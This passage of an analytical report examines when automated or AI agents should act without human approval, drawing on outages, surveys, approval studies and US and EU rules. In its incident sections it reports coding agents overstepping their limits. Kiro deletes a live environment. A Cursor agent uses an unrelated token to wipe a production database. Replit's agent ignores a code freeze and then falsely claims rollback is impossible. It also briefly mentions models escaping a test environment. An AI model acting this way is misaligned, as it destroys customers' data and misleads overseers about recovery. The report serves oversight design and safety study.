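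Customers also had trouble reporting problems. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage, the system responded with invalid data, so the site didn't bypass it and locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactor worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The limit will reduce the damage a faulty check can do, though it won't make the checks more accurate and may leave some broken machines in service longer during a real failure.

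### Kiro, December 2025: "delete and recreate"

The remaining cases involve LLM agents that were writing or repairing software, not containing attacks. These cases are therefore evidence of what can happen when an agent is able to delete things, but not of how well agents recognise attackers.

Kiro is Amazon's family of coding tools. Its team gives its own triage agent read-only access to the cloud, as described earlier. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let a Kiro agent change a live system in mid-December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper's four sources said that the agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment, and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The environment belonged to a service that customers use to track their cloud spending.

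The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. A senior employee described two outages in which engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer in one of 39 regions and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The region was in mainland China. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say in its reply how long it lasted. It also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro, by default, asks for authorisation before acting.

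The two sides also disagree about where a second incident happened. Amazon called the claim that it affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

### Access error and AI error

The main explanations of the Kiro outage don't exclude each other. The Financial Times's sources explain why someone or something tried to delete the environment, and Amazon explains why the deletion was possible. Let *d* be the chance that an agent attempts a destructive action during a task, and *a* the chance that its permissions and any approval gate let the attempt through. Then:

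chance of harm per task = *d* × *a*

If an agent attempts a wrongful deletion in one task out of 1,000, and its permissions allow half of those attempts, it does harm in one task out of 2,000. Tighter permissions that allowed only one attempt in 100 would reduce this to one task in 100,000. So would a more careful agent that had the original permissions but attempted such a deletion only once in 50,000 tasks. Either change would help, so it makes little sense to ask what share of the outage was due to AI.

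There is still disagreement about whether an engineer with the same permissions would have been as likely to make the mistake. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with them, but it published no counts to support this. The Financial Times's account doesn't establish the opposite either, since one bad decision by an agent is not evidence that engineers make fewer mistakes.

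After the incident, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. According to The Decoder, this fits poorly with Amazon's claim that the cause was simply user error. But the rule is weak evidence for either side, because a second reviewer can catch an engineer's mistake as well as an agent's. It would be more useful to know whether the engineer approved the deletion or had told Kiro not to ask, because that would show whether an approval step failed or was missing.

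A second dispute, in March, concerned Amazon's retail website. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) dates Amazon's two public rebuttals to 20 February and 11 March. In the March rebuttal, Amazon said that none of several recent incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki.

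Amazon also described this cause as "unrelated to AI" and said that its systems had allowed an engineering team's mistake to have a broader impact than it should have. That may best explain the size of the incident, but the AI's advice was still wrong. The mistake happened even under the most cautious of the arrangements described at the start, in which the tool only makes a recommendation and a person carries it out.

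Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document prepared for a meeting originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The deletion may have corrected an error or removed an embarrassing admission.

If a company classifies an outage as user error whenever a person gave the AI agent too much access or followed its advice, it will record almost no AI errors, however often the AI is wrong. It would learn more by recording separately what the AI proposed, who approved it, and which permission allowed it.

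### PocketOS, April 2026: a database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which its customers were using. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave the details the next day in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

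The agent was working in staging, a separate environment for testing changes, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. This required a token, a kind of password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses and didn't know it could also delete volumes. With one command, the agent deleted the production database in nine seconds.

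The backups stored on the same volume were also lost. The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it, but when customers arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's account (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*) matches most of this. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through its programming interface (API) was immediate and could not be undone. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API.

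PocketOS's token gave access to the whole account. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab disagrees and lists narrower tokens, including ones restricted to a single project, but concedes that the process didn't make the right choice obvious.

Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's message of 27 April announcing the recovery and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway confirmed the restoration. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up backups, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable on the dashboard. The data was therefore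 probably restored from the off-site copies, though he doesn't describe the recovery step by step.

Reversing the deletion took about three days. Crane said that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. The recovery couldn't undo Saturday's disruption to the rental companies. Any bookings PocketOS accepted over the weekend went into the restored old database, so someone would have had to merge them with the recovered data.

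Another Railway customer had already lost a volume on 13 April. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, while the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. But PocketOS's recovery shows that API deletion did not always destroy the last copy.

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and presents its answer as a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. This fits the events, but an LLM writes such an explanation in response to the question, so it isn't a record of how the model chose the action. The answer also quotes a safety rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands". Git is version-control software, and a call to Railway's API isn't a git command, so the deletion violated the rule's purpose but not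 its wording. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model can't be the only safeguard, and that the token and the API have to enforce the limits themselves. The incident supports this conclusion, and would do so even if the rule had covered API calls.

Abdelwahab puts more of the blame on the agent, which he thinks could not properly gauge how much damage its actions could cause. Each company has an interest in emphasising the other's part. But Railway's changes are useful whoever was more at fault, since delaying deletions also protects against careless people and faulty scripts.

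### Replit, July 2025: a wrong answer about rollback

Nine months earlier, a coding agent from Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, deleted a user's production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. The agent then wrongly told the user that rollback was impossible.

The deletion and the wrong answer are separate errors, and the wrong answer could have done more harm. Suppose a rollback takes ten minutes, but the user believes the agent and spends two days re-entering data by hand before trying it. Reversing the deletion then takes two days, and the late rollback might also overwrite the re-entered data.

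After an agent makes a serious mistake, its claims about whether the mistake can be undone are unreliable. The user should ask the company that stores the data and make no further changes until the company answers.

Prisma, which makes database software, links to reports of two more cases. In one, an AI agent responded to a warning about a database's structure by deleting 87 tables. In the other, an agent deleted a database hosted on AWS along with its snapshots, the saved copies its owner could have used to restore it. Prisma mentions these cases while promoting a product meant to prevent such failures, so they are not a representative sample.

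### Permissions, confirmation, backups and reversal time

| Case | What had permission to do the damage | What should have stopped it | Was there an independent copy? | Reversal time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | A command that could reach the whole backbone | An audit tool, which had a bug | Not needed, as the failure was in the network | Almost 6 hours |
| AWS, 2025 | Programs that could replace and delete DNS plans | A check that had gone out of date | People restored the records by hand | 2 hours 37 minutes for the DNS records; over 14 hours for the whole disruption |
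| Kiro, 2025 | An agent with an engineer's unusually broad permissions | A second person's approval, which AWS didn't require in this case | Unclear | 13 hours, according to the Financial Times |
| PocketOS, 2026 | A token for the whole account | Written instructions to the agent | Yes, apparently at Railway | About 3 days |
| Replit, 2025 | An agent that could change the production database | A code freeze, which the agent did not observe | Rollback was possible | Unclear |

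In the three AI cases, the agent could delete something that its task didn't require it to delete. Agents are given such broad access partly for convenience, because an agent that uses an engineer's account can start work at once. An engineer may have excessive permissions for years without using them, but an agent that meets an obstacle may try any access it can find, as Cursor did when it used a token from an unrelated file. If agents often do this, an unused permission is more dangerous in an agent's account than in a person's, but one case isn't enough to tell how often they do.

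Confirmation would probably have helped PocketOS, because a person who had to type the production volume's name might have noticed that it wasn't the staging volume. It wouldn't help if the agent could type the name itself, so Crane wants confirmations that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to a person.

A backup protects against a mistaken deletion only if the same command can't delete the backup too. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund worth $124 billion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that copies in another region did not prevent the loss, and that the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company. Operators can check for this risk by listing everything that one account or token can delete and seeing whether at least one backup is not on the list.

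Railway's 48-hour delay would have worked for PocketOS, because Crane noticed the deletion quickly and contacted Railway within ten minutes. But the agent deleted the database on a Friday afternoon, and a company where nobody looked until nine on Monday morning would have discovered the deletion more than 60 hours later, after the delay had expired. A company that closes at weekends needs a longer delay or an immediate warning whenever a deletion is scheduled.

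The companies' repairs also differed. AWS could correct the race condition in its own software, so that exact collision shouldn't recur. After the Kiro and PocketOS incidents, Amazon and Railway announced safeguards around the agent, such as peer review and delayed deletion. Neither makes an agent less likely to attempt a deletion. In the terms used earlier, peer review lowers *a*, while delayed deletion mainly reduces the permanent loss if the attempt succeeds.

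### Why these cases give no error rate

These incidents don't show whether AI agents are more dangerous than engineers or ordinary scripts, because nobody has published how many changes agents make to live systems without doing harm. Suppose agents caused five serious deletions in a year. The rate would be one in 10,000 if they made 50,000 changes, about as often as a careful engineer might cause an outage, but one in 10 million if they made 50 million.

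The share of failures that reaches the news is unknown, as it is for faulty security products. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views, according to Leib, while the customer who lost a volume at the same company 11 days earlier got a single reply in a support thread.

A fair comparison would also need similar tasks. Engineers may give agents the easy changes and keep the risky ones for themselves, which would make agents look safer than they are. Or they may turn to agents when a system is already failing and time is short, which would make agents look worse.

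Even with good records, comparing rates of rare mistakes takes a lot of data. Suppose that engineers cause an outage in one of every 10,000 changes and agents cause one in every 5,000. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need records of about 235,000 changes by each. Amazon may be one of the few companies with that many records. Its statement that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools would be much more informative if it published the number of changes behind it.

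## Surveys of practitioners and studies of human approval

Companies rarely publish how often their AI systems act or make mistakes, but several surveys have asked security staff how much freedom they give these systems. Most respondents say AI needs a person's approval before it acts. Recent experiments suggest that people approve many of the actions they should reject.

### How many organisations let AI act alone

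*The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), by the security company Darktrace, reports that only 14% of security professionals allow AI to take remediation actions in their security operations center (SOC) without a human. Darktrace surveyed more than 1,500 IT security leaders in 14 countries, and Security Boulevard's *Navigating the AI Revolution in Cybersecurity* (2026) covered the results in February 2026. Respondents chose one description of the "level of AI autonomy in your SOC today". The table compares the answers of chief information security officers (CISOs) with those of threat analysts.

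| Answer | Everyone | CISOs | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 9% |
| AI can act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 58% |
| AI only recommends | 13% | 5% | 27% |
| AI plays no role | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 4% |

CISOs were twice as likely as analysts to report independent action. Darktrace suspects that the CISOs overestimate what their organisations have deployed. This is plausible, but the two groups may also work at different kinds of company.

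Respondents could give only one answer for a whole SOC, even though a SOC may let software quarantine files but not disable accounts. Some may also not count a product's built-in responses as AI. For example, Microsoft Defender's "semi" setting still lets attack disruption contain devices without approval, but a customer using it could easily have chosen the second answer. The true share of SOCs where software sometimes acts alone is therefore probably higher than 14%.

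In the same survey, 74% said they were limiting AI's autonomy until its explanations improve. But 89% said they had good visibility into the AI's reasoning, so poor explanations may not be the main reason for these limits. Both figures appear in *How to Evaluate AI Vendors* (Bali, 2026), which offers advice to buyers on Darktrace's website. Darktrace sells software that responds to threats autonomously, and it benefits if buyers conclude that they need a product with better explanations.

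The SANS Institute's surveys use different questions. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) covers 536 practitioners whose organisations were using AI or planning to. Among those using it, 7% called their deployment "fully autonomous", meaning that AI operates with very little oversight. This figure doesn't conflict with Darktrace's, because the SANS description is stricter and respondents could instead choose answers such as "mission-critical". Another SANS survey, on detection and response, put full automation at 13%, according to an undated summary by OPSWAT, a security company.

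In Bromiley's survey, 37% were confident in AI making incident response decisions without human involvement, although about two-thirds said an AI tool had misled their team at least once in the past year. Only 37% tracked precision. The others have not measured *p*, the probability that an alert is real, so they can't tell whether it exceeds the threshold for acting. Fourteen companies, including Microsoft and Google, sponsored the survey (SANS, 2026).

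The SANS (2026) SOC survey, published in June, found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine learning but only 36% have built it into a defined workflow. The SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report, which covers about 200 SOCs, is the closest to an independent survey. CyberSensus reports that 10% of those SOCs rated the value AI had delivered as excellent and 19% as good. These ratings are weak evidence about autonomy, since a SOC can get good value from software that only summarises alerts.

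In IT operations, Grafana Labs (2026) found that 77% of practitioners saw value in autonomous AI actions, while 15% did not yet trust AI to act for them and 8% saw no value in it. Dynatrace reports that people verify 69% of AI agents' decisions, and that 45% of organisations have difficulty defining when an agent needs approval. Both companies sell monitoring software.

### The report that four in five had outages

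*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) reported that 81% of surveyed engineering leaders had seen a production incident or service outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. Undo, which sells debugging software, conducted the survey in July and August, questioning 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and British companies that develop mission-critical software.

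This figure covers faults in code written before an incident, whereas automated response changes a system during one. It also includes incidents that fell short of an outage, and a "link" to an AI tool doesn't necessarily mean the tool caused the incident. The figure isn't a failure rate either. If a company released 500 AI-assisted changes in six months, a failure rate of one in 300 would give it an 81% chance of at least one incident. Without a comparable figure for code written by people, the survey can't show whether AI made outages more common.

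Undo also reports that 93% of the leaders surveyed said an AI hallucination, a confident but false statement, had led to a wrong diagnosis of an issue's root cause.

### How often reviewers accept a wrong verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested for it among professional security analysts, using an agent sold by his employer, Microsoft. Each analyst judged 25 emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Bono randomly assigned 56 analysts to see the agent's verdicts and explanations, and 52 to work without it. Another 59 saw the emails in the agent's order but without its verdicts.

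The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono created some by changing its verdict and explanation. Each analyst's queue contained one malicious email labelled harmless and one harmless email labelled malicious.

| Analyst's error | With the agent's verdicts | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the malicious email that the agent called harmless | 46% | 17% |
| Flagged the harmless email that the agent called malicious | 54% | 48% |

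The first result is strong evidence of automation bias, and it occurred even though Bono had told the analysts roughly how often the agent was wrong. He concludes from the second result that analysts don't automatically accept the agent's verdict that an email is malicious. But each analyst saw only one such email, so the true effect could be anywhere from a 13-point decrease to a 25-point increase.

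The second row also more closely matches an approval gate for containment, where the reviewer is meant to stop action against harmless targets. About half of the analysts failed at this with or without the agent. The scoring may have encouraged these failures, because analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and only one for a harmless email. Analysts who would be held responsible for disconnecting a hospital computer might be more careful.

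Bono recommends that people stop reviewing the emails that the agent labels harmless, because reviewers mostly agree with it. Ending these reviews gives up some protection. Suppose 5 of every 100 such emails are malicious, the rate he gave the analysts. At the accuracy they showed with the agent, analysts would catch about 3 of the 5 and wrongly flag about 13 of the other 95. Whether the reviews are worth their time depends on how much harm a missed phishing email does.

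Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Some of the difference may instead arise because people who click through quickly reach 50 prompts sooner.

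Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed, so using both would have raised the share only to 89.6%. However, Anthropic was promoting auto mode as the new default, and its comparison doesn't include how often auto mode blocked harmless commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. The danger was also visible in the commands themselves, so the study didn't test cases where a person has information that the software lacks. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

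Other research suggests that automation bias depends on the reviewer and the task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker evidence of the bias in studies where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. But Bono's analysts missed far more threats when the agent was wrong, even though they were experts doing a familiar task.

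The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. A SOC that lets analysts approve with one click but asks them to justify each rejection in writing is therefore likely to get too many approvals.

### Four hundred approvals in a shift

An analyst who had to decide on 400 proposed actions in an eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each, with no breaks or other work. Some SOCs receive enough alerts for this to happen, although not every alert leads to a proposed action. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a vendor's survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners. The median was roughly 100 alerts a day, but 27% of organisations received 500 or more.

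SANS's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, allows ten minutes of attention for each alert. At that pace, 400 decisions would occupy more than eight analysts for a full shift.

Even if reviews take 60 seconds on average, less than the average of 72 seconds available, proposals will queue, because alerts arrive irregularly and some reviews take longer than others. If arrivals and review times vary at random, as simple queueing models assume, a proposal waits about five minutes on average before the analyst opens it. In a real attack, alerts come in bursts. If 100 of the 400 proposals arrive within ten minutes, the analyst has to decide on each in six seconds or let some of them wait.

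An analyst has more time to review each action when fewer are sent for approval. If 35% were sent, as in GuardedAct, the analyst would see 140 proposals and have almost three and a half minutes for each.

Letting people set rules in advance may reduce the approval workload less than designers hope. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately let through about 40% of those seven. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the seven.

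The rules decided few actions in advance, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. A company that writes "ask a person" into most of its playbooks could have the same problem.

### What a reviewer needs to see

An approval prompt such as "Isolate FIN-LAPTOP-23?" gives an analyst almost no information on which to base a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched approval off, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. For example, a prompt may show a command that starts a script but not what the script will do to the user's files. Because all 290 reports describe damage, they can't show how often approval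 prevented it.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to improve the prompts. The study gave 80 volunteers 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests. In one scenario, a user had told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file the agent proposed to send contained the full invoice data.

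| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of events | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

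Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of organising that information is uncertain, because the adjusted difference between the last two rows was 7.9 points with a 95% interval that included zero. The best prompt took twice as long as the simplest one, and reviewers using it still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Reviewers in practice may do worse, since they see far fewer unsafe requests and so have less reason to expect one.

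For the laptop that may have ransomware, a useful prompt would include:

- **The evidence, including evidence against the proposal.** The program rewrote several hundred documents in a minute, but the IT department had scheduled a new encryption tool for that morning.
- **Who would be affected.** Isolation would cut off one employee. If 300 other laptops have raised the same alert, the prompt should mention it, because the analyst is then really deciding about the detection rule.
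- **The undo step.** An analyst can reconnect the laptop in ten minutes, but the employee loses the working time in between. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners' permission decisions, also suggests making recoverability visible in prompts.
- **The cost of waiting.** If the program is ransomware, it will encrypt several hundred more documents each minute. Without this information, the analyst can't tell whether there is time to phone the employee.

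Hossain and colleagues take the facts in their approval prompt from a recorder separate from the agent, because an agent that has misunderstood its task will also describe it wrongly. They recommend checking an action again if it changes after approval.

Reviewers may engage more when asked about something larger than a single command. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of Claude's plans. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, since a user can dislike a harmless plan. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that approval systems show the most information for plans and file edits, while most prompts in deployed products show only a raw one-line command.

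### Whether approval is worth the delay

The best argument for human approval is that people have information the system lacks. An analyst may remember that a colleague is moving files to a new server that night, or can ask a laptop's owner about an unfamiliar program. A reviewer who sees only the system's evidence and has a minute to decide can rarely use such information.

Let *a* be the share of correct proposals that a reviewer approves, and *b* the share of mistaken ones. With *p*, *D*, *R* and *F* as before, and assuming that nobody acts after a rejection, the expected benefit of a proposal that goes through the gate is:

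*p* × *a* × (*D* − *R*) − (1 − *p*) × *b* × (*R* + *F*)

Fully automatic action has *a* = *b* = 1, and doing nothing has zero benefit. The best prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested gives *a* = 0.858 and *b* = 0.242. Their volunteers were not security analysts, so the following results are only illustrative.

For the laptop, the gate is the best of the three options only when an alert is between about 0.4% and 8% likely to be real. Above 8%, automatic isolation is better, because rejecting a correct isolation does far more harm than isolating the laptop by mistake. For the central login server, the gate is best when the alert is between about 26% and 87% likely to be real.

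Those ranges do not account for delay. If an attack on the login server does half its damage while the proposal waits for approval, requiring approval is the best option only between about 41% and 62%.

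## Official rules: what law and standards require of rollback and oversight

Such calculations are useful only if an organisation may decide for itself whether a person must approve an action, and it usually may. Binding rules in the United States and the European Union require organisations to control changes, keep backups and recover from failures, but hardly any require a person's approval before security software acts. Most official texts that do call for approval are non-binding guidance.

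### NIST's incident guidance and security controls

SP 800-61 revision 3 (Nelson et al.) offers incident response advice for most organisations, whatever their size or sector. It labels some items "recommendations", meaning organisations should do them, and others "considerations", meaning organisations should consider doing them. Automatic containment is only a consideration, while letting incident handlers choose and carry out containment by hand is a recommendation. An organisation can therefore follow the guidance without automating containment, but if it does automate, staff should still be able to act themselves. The guidance recommends automation for earlier steps, such as monitoring logs and reporting confirmed incidents.

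The guidance has no rule on reversing a mistaken containment. It comes closest in a note on how long a measure should last, which distinguishes emergency workarounds that staff must remove within hours, temporary ones they must remove within two weeks, and permanent solutions. Nelson and colleagues also suggest that the incident policy name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down equipment. If an outside company handles incidents, the contract should cover whether it may deactivate a service on its own.

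SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has more force because federal agencies must apply a selection of its controls to all their systems except national security systems. NIST groups the controls into baselines for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. Other organisations can adopt the catalogue voluntarily or agree to it in a contract.

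| Control | What it requires | Baselines | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-4(1), automated incident handling | Automated tools that support incident handling | Moderate, high | Which tools |
| IR-4(5), automatic disabling | A configurable ability to disable the system after certain security violations | None | Which violations |
| AC-7, failed logins | An automatic response to repeated failed logins, such as locking the account | All | How many attempts, which response, how long |
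| CM-3, change control | Review and approval of proposed changes, with records | Moderate, high | Which changes need control |
| CM-2(3), earlier configurations | Keeping earlier versions of the approved configuration to support rollback | Moderate, high | How many versions |
| CP-10, recovery | Returning the system to a known state after a disruption, compromise or failure | All | The time allowed |

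None of NIST's baselines includes automatic disabling, and NIST advises organisations that choose it to consider whether it conflicts with their need to keep operating. The control that mentions rollback applies to configurations, so it would help staff reverse a bad firewall setting but not necessarily a mistaken account lock.

The most useful precedent is the ordinary control on failed logins, in which software locks the account without human approval. NIST notes that these locks are usually temporary and release automatically, because they could otherwise deny service to legitimate users. This is time-limited containment, which ends by itself unless someone renews it. Federal rules have thus long accepted automatic action against an account when the action is narrow and expires.

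In June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities rapidly and lets them defer lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). The directive covers civilian executive agencies and does not apply directly to their contractors, according to *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert on wiley.law. An agency that installs fixes faster has less time to test them, so it depends more on being able to roll them back.

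NIST's planned guidance on AI and cybersecurity is unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) was released as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, with comments due by 30 January 2026. NIST says it covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and thwarting attacks that use AI. The project page still listed its status as "Reviewing Comments" after three working sessions in April and May 2026. The page is now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, with "SI" standing for "super intelligence", but the draft's title still refers to AI.

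### Advice on AI agents and industrial equipment

The most specific official advice on agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. The advice is not law in any of these countries.

The agencies advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Before a high-impact action, a person should approve it in addition to several agents. Approval by several agents is enough for actions with moderate stakes. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also want a way to return an agent to earlier, known-good behaviour, which is different from reversing the agent's changes to other systems.

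Some of this advice doesn't suit containment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, read strictly, rules out an agent that disconnects computers. They also advise that an agent stop and consult a person when it is uncertain. Although that is safe for an agent that pays invoices, a containment agent that stops may leave an attacker connected. By the earlier figures, isolating a laptop is worthwhile even if the alert is only 2% likely to be real.

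The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), a companion guide for security teams, is more permissive. It describes AI running several playbooks simultaneously at machine speed while people oversee high-impact decisions and review proposals in uncertain cases. But it also recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Disconnecting a laptop changes its state, so a company that followed this wording literally would need approval for every containment action and lose the speed the guide recommends.

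The guide calls for human approval before destructive or irreversible changes during recovery. Its examples include data rollback, which can discard good changes along with bad ones.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) addressed reversal again in July 2026, after OpenAI's models had left a test environment and accessed Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. It advised organisations to ensure that they can review, audit and "where necessary" reverse AI-driven actions, but did not say how quickly they should be able to do so.

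Advice on operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators, is stricter because a wrong action there can injure people. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), released jointly with NSA (2025) and other agencies, warns that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". It also tells operators to obtain control over when a vendor's AI features are on or off. Staff should practise checking the AI's output against other sensors and running equipment without it, so that they can still operate the plant by hand if a faulty AI system has to be switched off.

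### European rules on failed changes and continuity

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025. Article 9 allows these companies to use automated mechanisms that isolate affected systems during a cyberattack. It also requires them to design their network connections so that the connections can be cut instantly, but it doesn't require a person to approve each cut.

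DORA is more demanding about changes. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which supplies the details, requires most financial companies to have:

- fallback procedures for aborting a change or recovering from one that failed, with named responsibilities
- independence between the functions that approve changes and those that request or carry them out
- safeguards for emergency changes, which staff must document, reassess and approve afterwards

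These duties cover changes to software, hardware, systems and "security parameters". Blocking an address changes a firewall's settings, so the duties probably apply. Disabling an account is less clear, because the regulation deals with access rights in a separate article. Unless a company treats every automatic containment action as a change and prepares a fallback for each, it may have no planned way to reverse the one it uses most.

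DORA also requires companies to back up data and to set recovery objectives for each function. These are limits on how long the function may be unavailable and how much recent data may be lost. Companies set the limits themselves, taking into account how critical the function is.

Outside finance, the main EU law is the NIS2 Directive, which binds companies through national legislation. It covers mostly medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health, transport and digital services. Article 21 requires incident handling and business continuity, including backups and disaster recovery, but does not mention automatic containment or human approval.

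Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 adds detail for cloud providers, managed security companies and certain other digital businesses. If an emergency prevents them from following their normal change procedure, they must record the result of the change and explain why they couldn't follow the procedure. They must also monitor their systems in a way that minimises both false positives and false negatives. No single detector can minimise both, because lowering its alert threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless activity. The company has to choose the balance, and the regulation gives no method for doing so.

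### When the AI Act requires human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

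The EU AI Act does not generally require human approval before a system acts. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain biometric identification systems. A containment agent that acts without waiting for approval could comply with Article 14 if staff could monitor it, stop it and reverse its decisions. "Reverse the output" would presumably cover re-enabling a disabled account, but the Act does not specify whether it also covers the consequences of disabling the account.

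These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery.

Annex III includes AI systems intended as "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. A recital, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, refers to another directive for the list of such infrastructure. The list includes internet exchange points, DNS and cloud providers, data centres and public communications networks.

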